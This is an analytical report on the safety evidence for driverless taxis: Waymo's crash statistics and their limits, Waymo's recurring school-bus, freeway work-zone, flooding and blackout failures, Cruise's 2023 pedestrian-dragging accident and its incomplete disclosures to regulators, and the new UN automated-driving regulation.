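Waymo's employees wrote the release criteria and most of the studies of its crashes. Waymo says that journals have peer-reviewed its methods and that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculations. The IIHS study is more independent because its researchers made their own comparison, but they still relied on Waymo for the mileage and on the companies whose vehicles were involved for accounts of the crashes.

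Those accounts can mislead. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a single-author preprint, used a language model to classify the crashes of all US operators. The model read only the companies' narratives, and it identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only seven of the 26 crashes where federal data on the points of contact did. In 20 of 112 crashes in which an airbag deployed, the narrative did not mention the airbag or give the model any sign that the crash was reportable. Teoh and colleagues avoided that gap by using the separate airbag entry, but they judged much else from the same kind of text.

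Empty cars also make the injury figures look better, since nobody inside can be hurt. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had no occupants. Jang compared driverless cars from all operators with human-driven cars and found that occupancy explained about 42% of the difference in the share of sufficiently serious crashes that injured someone. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in its car, and that airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer to the suggestion that empty cars explain most of the improvement.

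Choosing which humans to use as the benchmark is harder. The average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and Teoh and colleagues say that beating it does not by itself make a car safe. Waymo defends using the average because it shows how the service changes existing risk. It adds that nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for those miles. If sober, attentive drivers had half the average injury crash rate, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would still be 64% fewer than expected at that rate.

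The average also hides differences between software versions. Suppose a faulty release doubled the injury rate for the last 5 million miles. It would add three or four crashes to the total and raise the reported rate from 0.67 to 0.69 per million miles. Waymo acknowledges that it groups versions together because smaller samples would give less certain results, and says its release process is meant to judge each version. The crash rate also leaves out failures that don't cause a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. Chen (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* that NHTSA is investigating whether Waymo's cars still do this after a recall.

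Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on autonomous vehicle safety, objects to the idea that testing produces safety. In a talk described by James (2026) in *Testing alone is not enough to improve embodied AI safety*, he said that developers also need safety engineering, cybersecurity, and an understanding of machine learning and of how people interact with computers. Safety engineers try to identify hazards and design protections against them before a test exposes the hazards. Developers can plan a test of flooded streets, for example, only if somebody has thought of flooding, and the test does not determine what the car should do when its sensors give conflicting readings of the water.

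Koopman was speaking about embodied AI in general. Waymo agrees with him on paper, since its twelve criteria include hazard analysis and cybersecurity as well as tests, but the published criteria cannot show how well it does this work. The crash record is good evidence that the released versions were, on average, much safer than human drivers on the same kinds of street, but weaker evidence that Waymo's simulations predicted this. Favarò and colleagues say that the company compares its predictions with later performance, but their paper gives no predicted crash rates that outsiders could check against the real ones.

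### What other operators disclose

Waymo still discloses more than its competitors do. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles driven, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Teoh and colleagues add that some other companies release very limited figures. By this account, outsiders cannot calculate comparable crash rates for Tesla, Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox or Avride, a smaller developer.

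The IIHS sample contains ten Zoox crashes that a person might have reported to the police, none of which happened in driverless operation. Ten crashes would be about a quarter of the human rate if Zoox had driven 10 million miles, but two and a half times that rate if it had driven 1 million.

Without mileage data, Jang compares types of crash instead. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one car turns across another's path make up a smaller share of automated cars' crashes than of human drivers'. This comparison can include every operator, but it doesn't show whether one company's cars crash more often than another's. Companies also fill in the crash reports differently. Waymo enters "none" as the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise, a former competitor, entered a remote operator. When Jang searched the reports from 2021 to 2024 for "none", 455 of the 456 crashes were Waymo's.

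## Waymo failures that returned after repair, and fleets that stopped together

From September 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses, drove into closed freeway lanes and entered flooded streets. Each problem came back after the company acted on it. In December 2025, many of the cars stopped together during a power cut in San Francisco. Little of this is in the crash record, because Waymo reported no collisions from the school bus faults or the freeway entries.

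Waymo described three of these faults to NHTSA in recall notices, which formally report a safety defect and its remedy. Waymo owns its cars and repairs most defects with software updates, so a recall rarely takes them off the road. The notices give dates for each fault and repair, so outsiders can compare them with later events.

### A school bus fault that came with an update

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals and stay stopped. The federal investigation began on 17 October 2025 with NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which followed media reports.

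Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software includes a function that keeps the car from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car that had correctly stopped or slowed for a school bus sometimes registered that it was holding up the bus or another priority vehicle. It then drove on while the school bus's lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

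Engineers call this a regression, a fault that an update introduces into something that used to work. The update changed the prediction software, but the fault made the car break a traffic rule. A test that ended once the car had stopped for the bus would have missed it. Testers would have had to keep the simulation running until the bus pulled in its stop arm, and place vehicles so that the car appeared to block one of them.

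Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September, and the first known violation followed on 22 September. In October, Waymo's engineers noticed that violations had become more frequent and traced the cause. They sent out a correction between 5 and 17 November, outside the normal release schedule. By then the fault had led to 12 citations. Waymo formally recalled 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, when all of them already had the corrected software.

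BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that in November Austin's school district listed 19 violations, at least five of them after Waymo had told the district about a fix. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the district had counted 23 by late January, and that a district spokesperson said the violations had continued after the recall. Some of the five in the November list may have involved cars still waiting for the update, but that can't explain the later ones. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. Any that happened before the August release must have had another cause.

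### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

At least one later violation happened differently, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on the other side of the road. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

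The Waymo car was one of six vehicles that passed the bus, and people were driving the other five. But the Waymo car had been waiting correctly until a human agent gave it wrong information. In the terms of Avizienis and colleagues, a different fault caused the same failure as in the autumn. The November correction stopped the car from prioritizing getting out of the way, but it could not correct an agent's answer.

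Even a low rate of wrong answers can matter. Waymo's chief safety officer said in January that its cars met thousands of school buses a week. Suppose there are 2,000 such encounters, the cars ask for help in one in ten, and agents wrongly answer "No" 1% of the time. That gives

2,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 2

violations a week, even if the software never makes a mistake itself.

Waymo could require two agents to agree before a car moves. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong once in 10,000 questions, or about once a year. But two people looking at the same blurred image are likely to make the same mistake. Waymo could also require stronger evidence for a "No" than for a "Yes", because a wrong "Yes" briefly delays the car, while a wrong "No" may put a child at risk.

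### Whether the school bus repair worked

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to examine whether Waymo's fix had been adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified in its earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the total is not public and that opening a query is not a finding against the company.

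The repair could have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them came after it, because the period after it was much longer. Suppose there were 27 incidents in the nine weeks before the repair was complete and 36 in roughly 36 school weeks after it. The weekly rate would have fallen from three to about one. The repair would have removed one cause and left others, and what would matter to a parent is that cars were still passing buses about once a week.

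Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March 2026. The original fault produced 12 citations in about seven weeks. At that rate, the roughly 20 school weeks between the start of April and early November would have produced about 34. Getting none is very unlikely to be luck, provided that the cars still met school buses as often and the authorities enforced the law as strictly.

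Both statements can be true. The November 2025 repair did not end the violations, but in the following months they became much rarer or citations became less likely. A citation requires a camera or a witness, and an officer who acts on the evidence, so NHTSA's investigators need Waymo's logs to tell the two explanations apart.

### Three repairs for freeway work zones

Waymo began offering freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. The following spring, its cars entered freeway construction zones 13 times, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Six cars in Phoenix drove past signs marking a closed ramp, and seven in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

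Waymo said its vehicles entered the Bay Area construction zones because the software failed to recognise the zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The second reason resembles the school bus fault, where a sensible rule also overrode a more important one. This time Waymo did not blame a particular update. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles and software going back to March 2022.

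Each attempt at a repair came before another set of entries:

| Waymo's response in 2026 | Entries that followed |
| --- | --- |
| April: limits on freeway driving until the cars had better warning of closures | Seven in the Bay Area on 18 May |
| May to June: another pause, then new software and a recall | Eight from 1 October, including three near Burlingame on 5 November |
| 6 November: a narrower operating scope, to keep cars away from closures | Three on 9 November |

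The June software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car whenever it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* that Waymo began returning cars to freeways on 25 June and that riders could use them there again from late July.

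Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU. tras el ingreso de 11* (2026) counts 11 entries into closed freeway lanes after 1 October. The three on 9 November matter most for judging the last repair. Changing where and when cars may drive is usually the quickest protection, because it does not require better software. But the operator can only keep cars away from closures it knows about, and road crews can move cones at short notice.

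Some of these incidents felt very dangerous to passengers. One told CBS News (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*) that in May his robotaxi sped up among construction signs and flashing lights while police were nearby, and that he expected to die.

### California's freeway order

The day after the Burlingame entries, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. Video footage described in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) shows an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety".

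The DMV justified its order by noting that the November incidents came after a previous restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action over similar incidents in May. Waymo responded by suspending freeway rides in all five areas that had them, according to Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. It continued testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel. Philip Koopman welcomed the order as firmer than regulators' earlier actions, in comments quoted in WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026).

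The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. One covers the closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy. The other followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo finished updating its cars for that fault on 6 November. Like the school bus fault, it appeared only after the car had responded correctly.

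The DMV will lift its order when Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, but the announced condition includes no numerical threshold. If the DMV wanted 95% confidence that the cars would enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, they would have to encounter about 3,000 closures without entering any, by the rule of three. These would have to be different closures, because repeated encounters with the same one provide much less information.

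### Why several cars fail at the same place

The 13 spring entries happened on only three days: one on 11 April, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. Such clusters are typical of a common-cause failure, in which one fault or event makes several otherwise independent units fail. All the cars run the same software, so if one misreads a row of cones, the next probably will too.

Suppose 20 Waymo cars approach each closure during a night. In one version of this example, each car has an independent 1% chance of entering. In the other, 99 closures out of 100 cause no trouble, but every car enters the hundredth. The average is the same in both:

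20 × 0.01 = 0.2 entries per closure.

If the cars fail independently, the chance that seven or more enter the same closure is less than one in a billion. If they share the fault, all 20 cars enter one closure in every 100. A test that sends a single car through each simulated closure finds a 1% failure rate in both cases, so it cannot distinguish between them.

Several cars are much harder for a road crew to guard against than one stray car, because after the first has passed, workers may not expect six more. A fleet has an advantage over human drivers here, since the operator can warn all the other cars as soon as one enters a closure. The clusters suggest that in the spring these warnings came too late or did not work well enough, though the recall notice does not include the time between one car and the next.

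Shared software also means that a repair, or a decision to withdraw a service, affects every city at once. When California restricted freeway driving, riders in Phoenix, Miami and Austin lost it too. This was a reasonable precaution, since cars in those cities had the same weakness, but it means that a single fault can also make a service unavailable across the whole fleet.

### The car that detected the flood

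On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio drove into a flooded section of road with a 40 mph limit. The flood swept it away, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. Waymo states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car had detected water that might be too deep to cross, and that it slowed down but kept going.

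Two months earlier, Waymo had shown a flooded cul-de-sac among the scenes from its World Model. The video does not show whether engineers tested driving decisions in such a scene, on what kind of road, or what result they would have counted as a pass. The San Antonio car's sensors partly worked, so more realistic simulated sensor data would not by itself have prevented the accident. The car could have passed a test with perfectly realistic water if it only had to detect the flood and slow down.

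It is hard to write a better criterion for when a car should stop for water. Stopping for every wet patch on a fast road may cause a rear-end collision, but driving through every patch will eventually take the car into deep water. The right choice depends on the water's depth and current, which the car may not be able to measure from the surface, and on whether there is a safe place to stop or turn round. Waymo described the defect as a failure to stop on higher-speed roads, which suggests that its requirements differed with speed.

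On the day of the accident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off fast roads when the risk of flooding was high. It recalled 3,791 vehicles but offered these restrictions only as an interim remedy. On 11 May, NHTSA reminded the company that it still had to describe the final remedy.

Waymo's cars still entered flooded streets after the interim remedy, and in May the company paused its service in Georgia and Texas as a result, CBS News reported. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) lists flooding among the cars' recent difficulties in California in November, but gives no details. Weather restrictions work only if the forecast covers the right streets at the right time. A short, heavy storm can flood an underpass even when the citywide forecast shows little risk.

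### The San Francisco blackout

During the power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars waited for confirmation from remote staff and blocked streets. Waiting is a cautious choice for one car at a junction with dark traffic lights, but a power cut puts many cars in that position at once, and they all depend on the same staff.

This can quickly overwhelm remote assistance. Suppose a city has 600 robotaxis and ten remote agents, who each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 20 requests a minute. On a normal day, each car asks for help once every two hours. That makes five requests a minute, which keeps the agents busy only a quarter of the time.

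During the power cut, each car drives for an average of 20 minutes before it needs confirmation at a dark junction. If all 600 cars were moving, they would send

600 / 20 = 30 requests a minute,

ten more than the agents can answer. A queue forms, and cars that are waiting in it send no new requests. The queue therefore stops growing once the moving cars send only 20 requests a minute, which happens when 400 are moving and 200 are waiting. The average wait *W* is

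*W* = 600/20 − 20 = 10 minutes,

where the first 20 is the number of requests the agents answer per minute and the second is the number of minutes a car drives between requests.

A third of the fleet is now stopped, even though every car follows its instructions and every agent works at full speed. With twice as many cars and the same ten agents, the average wait rises to 40 minutes and 800 of the 1,200 cars are stopped. The real situation could be worse than in this simple model, because stopped cars block streets that moving cars need, and agents may take longer over unfamiliar junctions.

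A team of more than 15 agents could keep up with the original 600 cars, but most of them would have nothing to do on a normal day. The operator could instead call in extra staff during an emergency, if they can start work in time. It could also let cars cross dark junctions without a human check, which would remove the queue. Or it could park cars as soon as the queue starts to grow, while there are still free spaces.

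Averages hide this kind of failure. Suppose a car in this fleet is stuck for 0.1% of the time on ordinary days, and one power cut a year stops 200 cars for three hours. The power cut adds 600 car-hours of stuck time, out of a yearly total of about 5.3 million car-hours, so the share of time stuck rises only from 0.10% to 0.11%. An operator that tracked only the average might not notice the change, even though a fire engine behind a row of stopped cars would be delayed.

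Events other than power cuts can affect many cars at once. CBS News mentions traffic disruption involving Waymo cars during San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks. Unlike a power cut, a fireworks display is scheduled in advance, so an operator can plan staff and routes for it.

### Testing updates, staff and whole fleets

Waymo's release criteria already cover traffic rules and stranded cars, so the company knew that school buses and blocked streets matter. The hard part is making the tests large and long enough and including everything that affects the result.

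Detecting rare violations takes many trials. With 2,000 school bus encounters a week, the 12 citations in seven weeks amount to about one in 1,200 encounters. At that rate, 200 ordinary simulated encounters would have had an 84% chance of containing no violation, and about 3,500 would have been needed for a 95% chance of at least one. Simulation can easily supply that many, but it can reveal the fault only if the simulated buses, stop arms and neighbouring vehicles create the conditions that trigger it.

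Releasing the August update to a few cars first would not have helped much. If 5% of the fleet had received it, those cars would have met about 100 school buses a week and caused one citation every 12 weeks on average. Gradual release works well for faults that appear every day, but a fault this rare is likely to remain hidden until most of the fleet has the update. Engineers can find it sooner by comparing how the old and new versions behave in the same encounters. A car that starts to creep forward earlier than before is a warning, even if it stops again in time.

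After a repair, engineers usually add the incident to their tests so that later versions cannot repeat it unnoticed. This protects against the same fault in the same situation, but the freeway entries show that this may not cover much, because the next closure had different cones on a different road. To test a repair fairly, engineers need closures they did not use while developing it.

Tests should also cover the remote staff who answer the cars' questions. Testers could give a simulated car delayed, missing and wrong answers and observe what it does. In the Austin case, they might have found that a car would pass a school bus with its stop arms out because of one wrong answer. Such tests need a realistic estimate of how often remote staff make mistakes, which an operator can get by mixing questions with known answers into their normal work.

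Simulating the whole fleet requires hundreds of cars sharing the streets of one city, with a limited number of staff to answer their requests. Gigaflow ran up to 150 simulated agents in each world, so the computing is feasible for simplified traffic, though not necessarily with generated camera and lidar data for every car. An operator could also run a drill in which real staff answer requests from a simulated power cut while the actual fleet drives normally. The drill would measure how fast staff answer when the queue is long, which engineers would otherwise have to guess.

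## The Cruise accident of October 2023 and the operator's honesty

Waymo dated each fault and remedy in its recall notices, so outsiders could follow its failed repairs. Cruise, a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), gave regulators an incomplete account of a much worse accident. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of an empty Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) while trying to pull over.

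Most of the public evidence comes from a filing by Cruise (2024) that contains two reports the company commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated its dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the car's behaviour. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines in the two reports and drew safety lessons that neither firm had been asked for. The times below are relative to the moment the Cruise car hit the pedestrian:

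| Seconds | Event | Speed of the Cruise car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk beyond the junction, against the signal | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane and enters the Nissan's | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops because oncoming traffic blocks her way | About 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it | 18.4 mph |
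| −0.25 | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop | 0 |
| 1.83 | It moves off again with her underneath | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

### Whether the first impact was avoidable

The Cruise car had tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan, and the paths it predicted for them led to a collision. But its planning software checked only whether either would get in the car's path, and did not consider what would happen if they hit each other.

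Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her completely by starting to brake 0.78 seconds before the impact. She landed in its lane at that moment, so a car that waited for her to land would have had no time to recognise her and brake in time. A car that reacted when the Nissan hit her would have had another 2.1 seconds. At that point the car was travelling at 17.6 mph, roughly 75 feet from where it later hit her, and braking at half of *g* would have stopped it in about 21 feet. Exponent nevertheless concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted when the Nissan hit her, which is hard to reconcile with its own figures.

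Exponent also concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. It assumed that drivers need 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake, which is more than the 2.9 seconds available. For expected hazards, it gave response times of 1.1 to 1.6 seconds, which would make the total 2.2 to 2.8 seconds. A driver who had noticed a woman stranded in the next lane might therefore have stopped just in time.

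Koopman also criticises the car's earlier behaviour. It more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be out of its way when it arrived. The prediction was correct, but California law requires drivers to slow down or take other care when they approach someone in a crosswalk, and the extra speed left less time to react to anything unexpected.

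### How the car mistook the collision

In the terms of Avizienis and colleagues, the dragging was a failure that began with faults in the design and the map. The software used the tracks of nearby objects from just before the impact to work out where the car had been hit. The pedestrian was lying so close to the front of the car that its lidar could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact, which was an error in its internal state.

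A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop. After a side collision, the car was supposed to move to the outermost lane and stop there. It was already in that lane, but the map had the lane's edge wrong, so the software did not treat the car's position as a place to stop, and the car pulled forward.

Better pedestrian recognition alone would not have prevented the dragging, because the collision software treated everything that was not a vehicle or other large object as a possible person. It therefore responded as it would have to a correctly identified pedestrian. Exponent found no broken hardware and no software fault that could have contributed, but it used "fault" to mean a malfunction. Under the broader definition in the 2004 taxonomy, a design that moves a car without establishing where the person is has a fault even if every component works as intended.

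Ordinary crash-rate tests would miss this. Feng and colleagues' estimates, for example, depend on whether a simulated trip ends in a crash, so what the car does afterwards doesn't affect them. To find the fault, engineers would have had to continue the simulation after the impact, with a person on the ground whom the sensors could barely detect.

### A safe condition that required moving

Cruise designed the pullover to reach a minimal risk condition (earlier called a minimum-risk condition). Koopman points out that, despite the word "minimal", the industry definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Cruise was under public pressure to get its cars out of traffic lanes because they had blocked streets and emergency crews. Leaving the lane often reduces the risk of a crash, but the manoeuvre was safe only if nobody was under the car.

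The car paused for a twentieth of a second before it moved off. Remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. It stopped after 20 feet because the pedestrian's body interfered with a rear wheel, and the software treated the difference in wheel rotation as a malfunction. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet. Her legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software never identified them.

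Koopman recommends waiting for remote assistance after any detected collision. If a fleet had 1,000 minor collisions and one left a person under a car, waiting 30 seconds after each collision would block lanes for a total of about eight hours. Preventing one dragging is well worth that delay. This works only if the remote staff can see under and around the car, or send someone who can, and if the car stays where it is when they cannot tell whether anyone is there.

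### What Cruise told regulators

An engineer told colleagues at 3:45 the next morning that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath. More than 100 employees knew about the movement by the time Cruise met federal and state regulators later that morning. It appears as the "biggest issue" in notes from a preparatory meeting.

Cruise's plan was to play a 45-second video that included the dragging and wait for questions. Quinn Emanuel reconstructed what each audience received:

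| Audience | What Cruise showed | What Cruise said about the dragging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NHTSA, at a morning meeting | The full video, with interruptions; regulators did not see all of it clearly | Nothing |
| California's DMV, at a late-morning meeting | Probably the full video, with connection problems; the DMV recalls it ending at the first stop | Nothing |
| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), by phone | Nothing; the two sides dispute whether Cruise offered the video | Nothing |
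| City transport, police and fire officials, in the afternoon | The full video, several times | Confirmed that the car had moved with her underneath, when officials asked |
| Journalists | A shorter video that stopped around the impact | Nothing; Cruise said the car stopped immediately |

At the NHTSA meeting, the participants agreed that moving a car with a pedestrian underneath was the last thing anyone would want to do. They were probably discussing the rescue, but nobody from Cruise mentioned that its car had just done that.

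Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon. An hour later it filed the crash report that was due within a day under federal rules. The rules required details from before, during and after the crash, but the report left out the dragging. The paralegal who wrote it said he did not know about the dragging, although one of the lawyers responsible for approving the report had discussed the issue that morning. In a second report, due after ten days, Cruise stated that there were no updates. It did not disclose the dragging in a crash report until 3 November.

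Quinn Emanuel found poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but no proof that employees had intended to mislead the regulators. Its best argument is that a company trying to hide the dragging from the DMV would hardly have sent the video to NHTSA on the same day. However, the firm worked for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators. The statements to journalists are harder to excuse, because hours after senior leaders and communications staff had learned that the car had moved again, staff were still saying that it had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact.

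### Suspension, recall and the end of the service

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the car's behaviour was a danger to the public and that Cruise's omission had prevented the department from judging that danger properly. The DMV had learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise then paused its driverless service everywhere, and in November it recalled 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA, Cruise stated that a car with the updated software would have remained stationary in the October accident.

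Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned and that Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff. Cruise offered the CPUC $75,000 to settle its case, and in 2024 the commission approved a $112,500 penalty. That September, NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete crash reports. In November, Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine and admitted to the US Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, an admission that goes further than Quinn Emanuel's findings.

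Cruise never resumed its driverless service, which had been suspended for more than a year when GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The accident was not the only reason for GM's decision; the company cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business.

### What the other driver and the rarity of the event excuse

The Nissan's driver caused the first collision and fled, and San Francisco police found that driver most at fault. This excuses much of the Cruise car's part in the first impact, even if a better system might have avoided it, but not the dragging that followed. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

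Vogt called the accident an extremely rare "edge case". When engineers asked on 3 October whether to take the cars off the road until they had a fix, he and the chief operating officer said no, citing the fleet's overall safety record. Cruise said this was the first pedestrian injury involving its cars in over 5 million miles. But one injury in 5 million miles is statistically compatible with a true rate of almost one per million miles, so the record was too short to show that such injuries were very rare.

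The rarity of such accidents also matters less in judging whether the pullover design was safe, because that depends on how often the car responds correctly once somebody is underneath it. By Cruise's account, its cars had been in that situation once, and the response was wrong. Millions of miles without a pedestrian injury are no evidence of how the cars respond in that situation, and every other car with the same software could have made the same mistake.

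### Why honesty counts as evidence

The dragging was a failure of dependability, which Cruise could try to repair with new software. Cruise also left the dragging out of the briefings and reports, which damaged trust in the company. New software cannot restore that trust, because outsiders need reliable accounts of failures to judge whether a repair has worked.

Suppose a car further injures someone after 10% of its collisions, and a regulator reads 20 collision reports. If the company always discloses such injuries, the chance that none of the reports mentions one is

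0.9^20 ≈ 0.12,

so 20 clean reports are some evidence that the car does better than this. If the company always leaves them out, all 20 reports will be clean however dangerous the car is. A regulator that discovers one serious omission has to wonder which of these companies it is dealing with, and that doubt extends to mileage figures, test results and accounts of earlier crashes.

Cruise promised to rebuild trust, but as Stanford CIS (2024) argues, talk of restoring trust confuses how people see a company with how it behaves, and the better question is what Cruise would have to do to earn trust. Publishing the two reports was a start, but Cruise blacked out much of Exponent's analysis, including most of the explanation of how the car classified collisions, so other engineers cannot check that part.

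The problem may not be unique to Cruise. Luu, who republished the Quinn Emanuel report online with comments, argues that the conduct it condemns is normal at technology companies and that Cruise was probably more open than most. If so, companies that bring those habits to cars will need reporting rules that do not depend on regulators asking the right question.

### Reporting duties since the accident

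Since June 2025, federal rules have given companies five days to report a serious crash, in a single report that replaced the one-day report and its ten-day update. Companies also no longer have to report crashes that cause only minor property damage. The extra time may make reports more accurate, but lack of time was not Cruise's main problem, because its staff knew about the dragging before they filed the one-day report, and the ten-day report still omitted it.

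NHTSA's 2024 settlement placed stricter duties on Cruise, including reports on its mileage and software updates, but not on other companies. Since July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company must pass the notice on to the DMV. This gives the department an officer's account alongside the company's, but only for violations that an officer knows about. In the Cruise accident, firefighters and police arrived within minutes, but the car had already made its final stop, so they still needed the company's video to learn that it had moved.

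## Rules that ask for proof before deployment

Regulators who rely on crash reports learn of a danger only after a machine has put someone at risk, and Cruise's omissions showed that the reports can be incomplete. Several laws now require manufacturers to produce evidence before a machine enters service. The most detailed is a United Nations regulation on automated driving systems, which governments negotiated in Geneva at the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations.

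### When the UN regulation takes effect

The forum approved the requirements on 24 June 2026 (Gardner, 2026, *UN automated driving regulation*). The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports two votes, because the requirements belong to two treaties. More than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement voted, all in favour. Parties to this agreement recognise each other's approvals, so a manufacturer can sell a vehicle approved in one country in the others without further checks. Thirteen countries, including the United States, Canada and China, added the requirements to a 1998 agreement that has no mutual recognition.

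After the votes, the parties to the 1958 agreement still have six months to object before the regulation comes into force, according to a United Nations (2026) treaty notice dated 30 July. If more than a fifth of them object (at least 13 of the 62), the regulation fails. Otherwise it comes into force at the end of January 2027. electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported a wait of about one month, which conflicts with the notice. Under the 1998 agreement, each country is expected to start bringing all or part of the text into its own law, or to explain in writing why it can't, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

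Approval covers the vehicle and its driving system. National and local traffic law still determines where it may drive with nobody at the wheel.

### What a manufacturer has to show

The draft requires a vehicle to be free of unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The manufacturer has to support that claim with several kinds of evidence:

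| Requirement | What the manufacturer provides |
| --- | --- |
| Safety management system | Procedures for handling risk from development to service, which auditors inspect |
| Safety case | A structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk |
| Tests | Results from simulation, test tracks and real roads |
| Credibility | Evidence that each test method, including simulation, gives results that hold in the world |
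| Monitoring in service | Continuous performance data, and reports on serious events |

Few of these rules set a pass mark. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle rules, collects session reports from the drafting process. In them, a co-chair of the drafting group explains that the regulation relies more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. This approach suits machines that will meet situations nobody can list in advance, but it leaves much to the assessor's judgement.

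Draft guidance on GlobalAutoRegs would let assessors not only read documents but also ask for further tests and change the starting conditions, including at or beyond the edge of the operational design domain. A manufacturer that had tuned its software to one row of cones would then have to handle a different row. The vote on the guidance is scheduled for March, according to the timetable on GlobalAutoRegs, about two months after the regulation should take effect.

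Some provisions in the draft concern specific behaviour, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, quotes several to criticise them. One requires a vehicle to remain stationary after a collision "unless directed by a road safety agent". The Cruise vehicle that dragged a pedestrian while pulling over after a collision would have broken this rule. The Alliance objects that help may be slow to arrive in many parts of the country. This is true, but blocking a lane usually does less harm than dragging a pedestrian.

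### How much a simulated result may count

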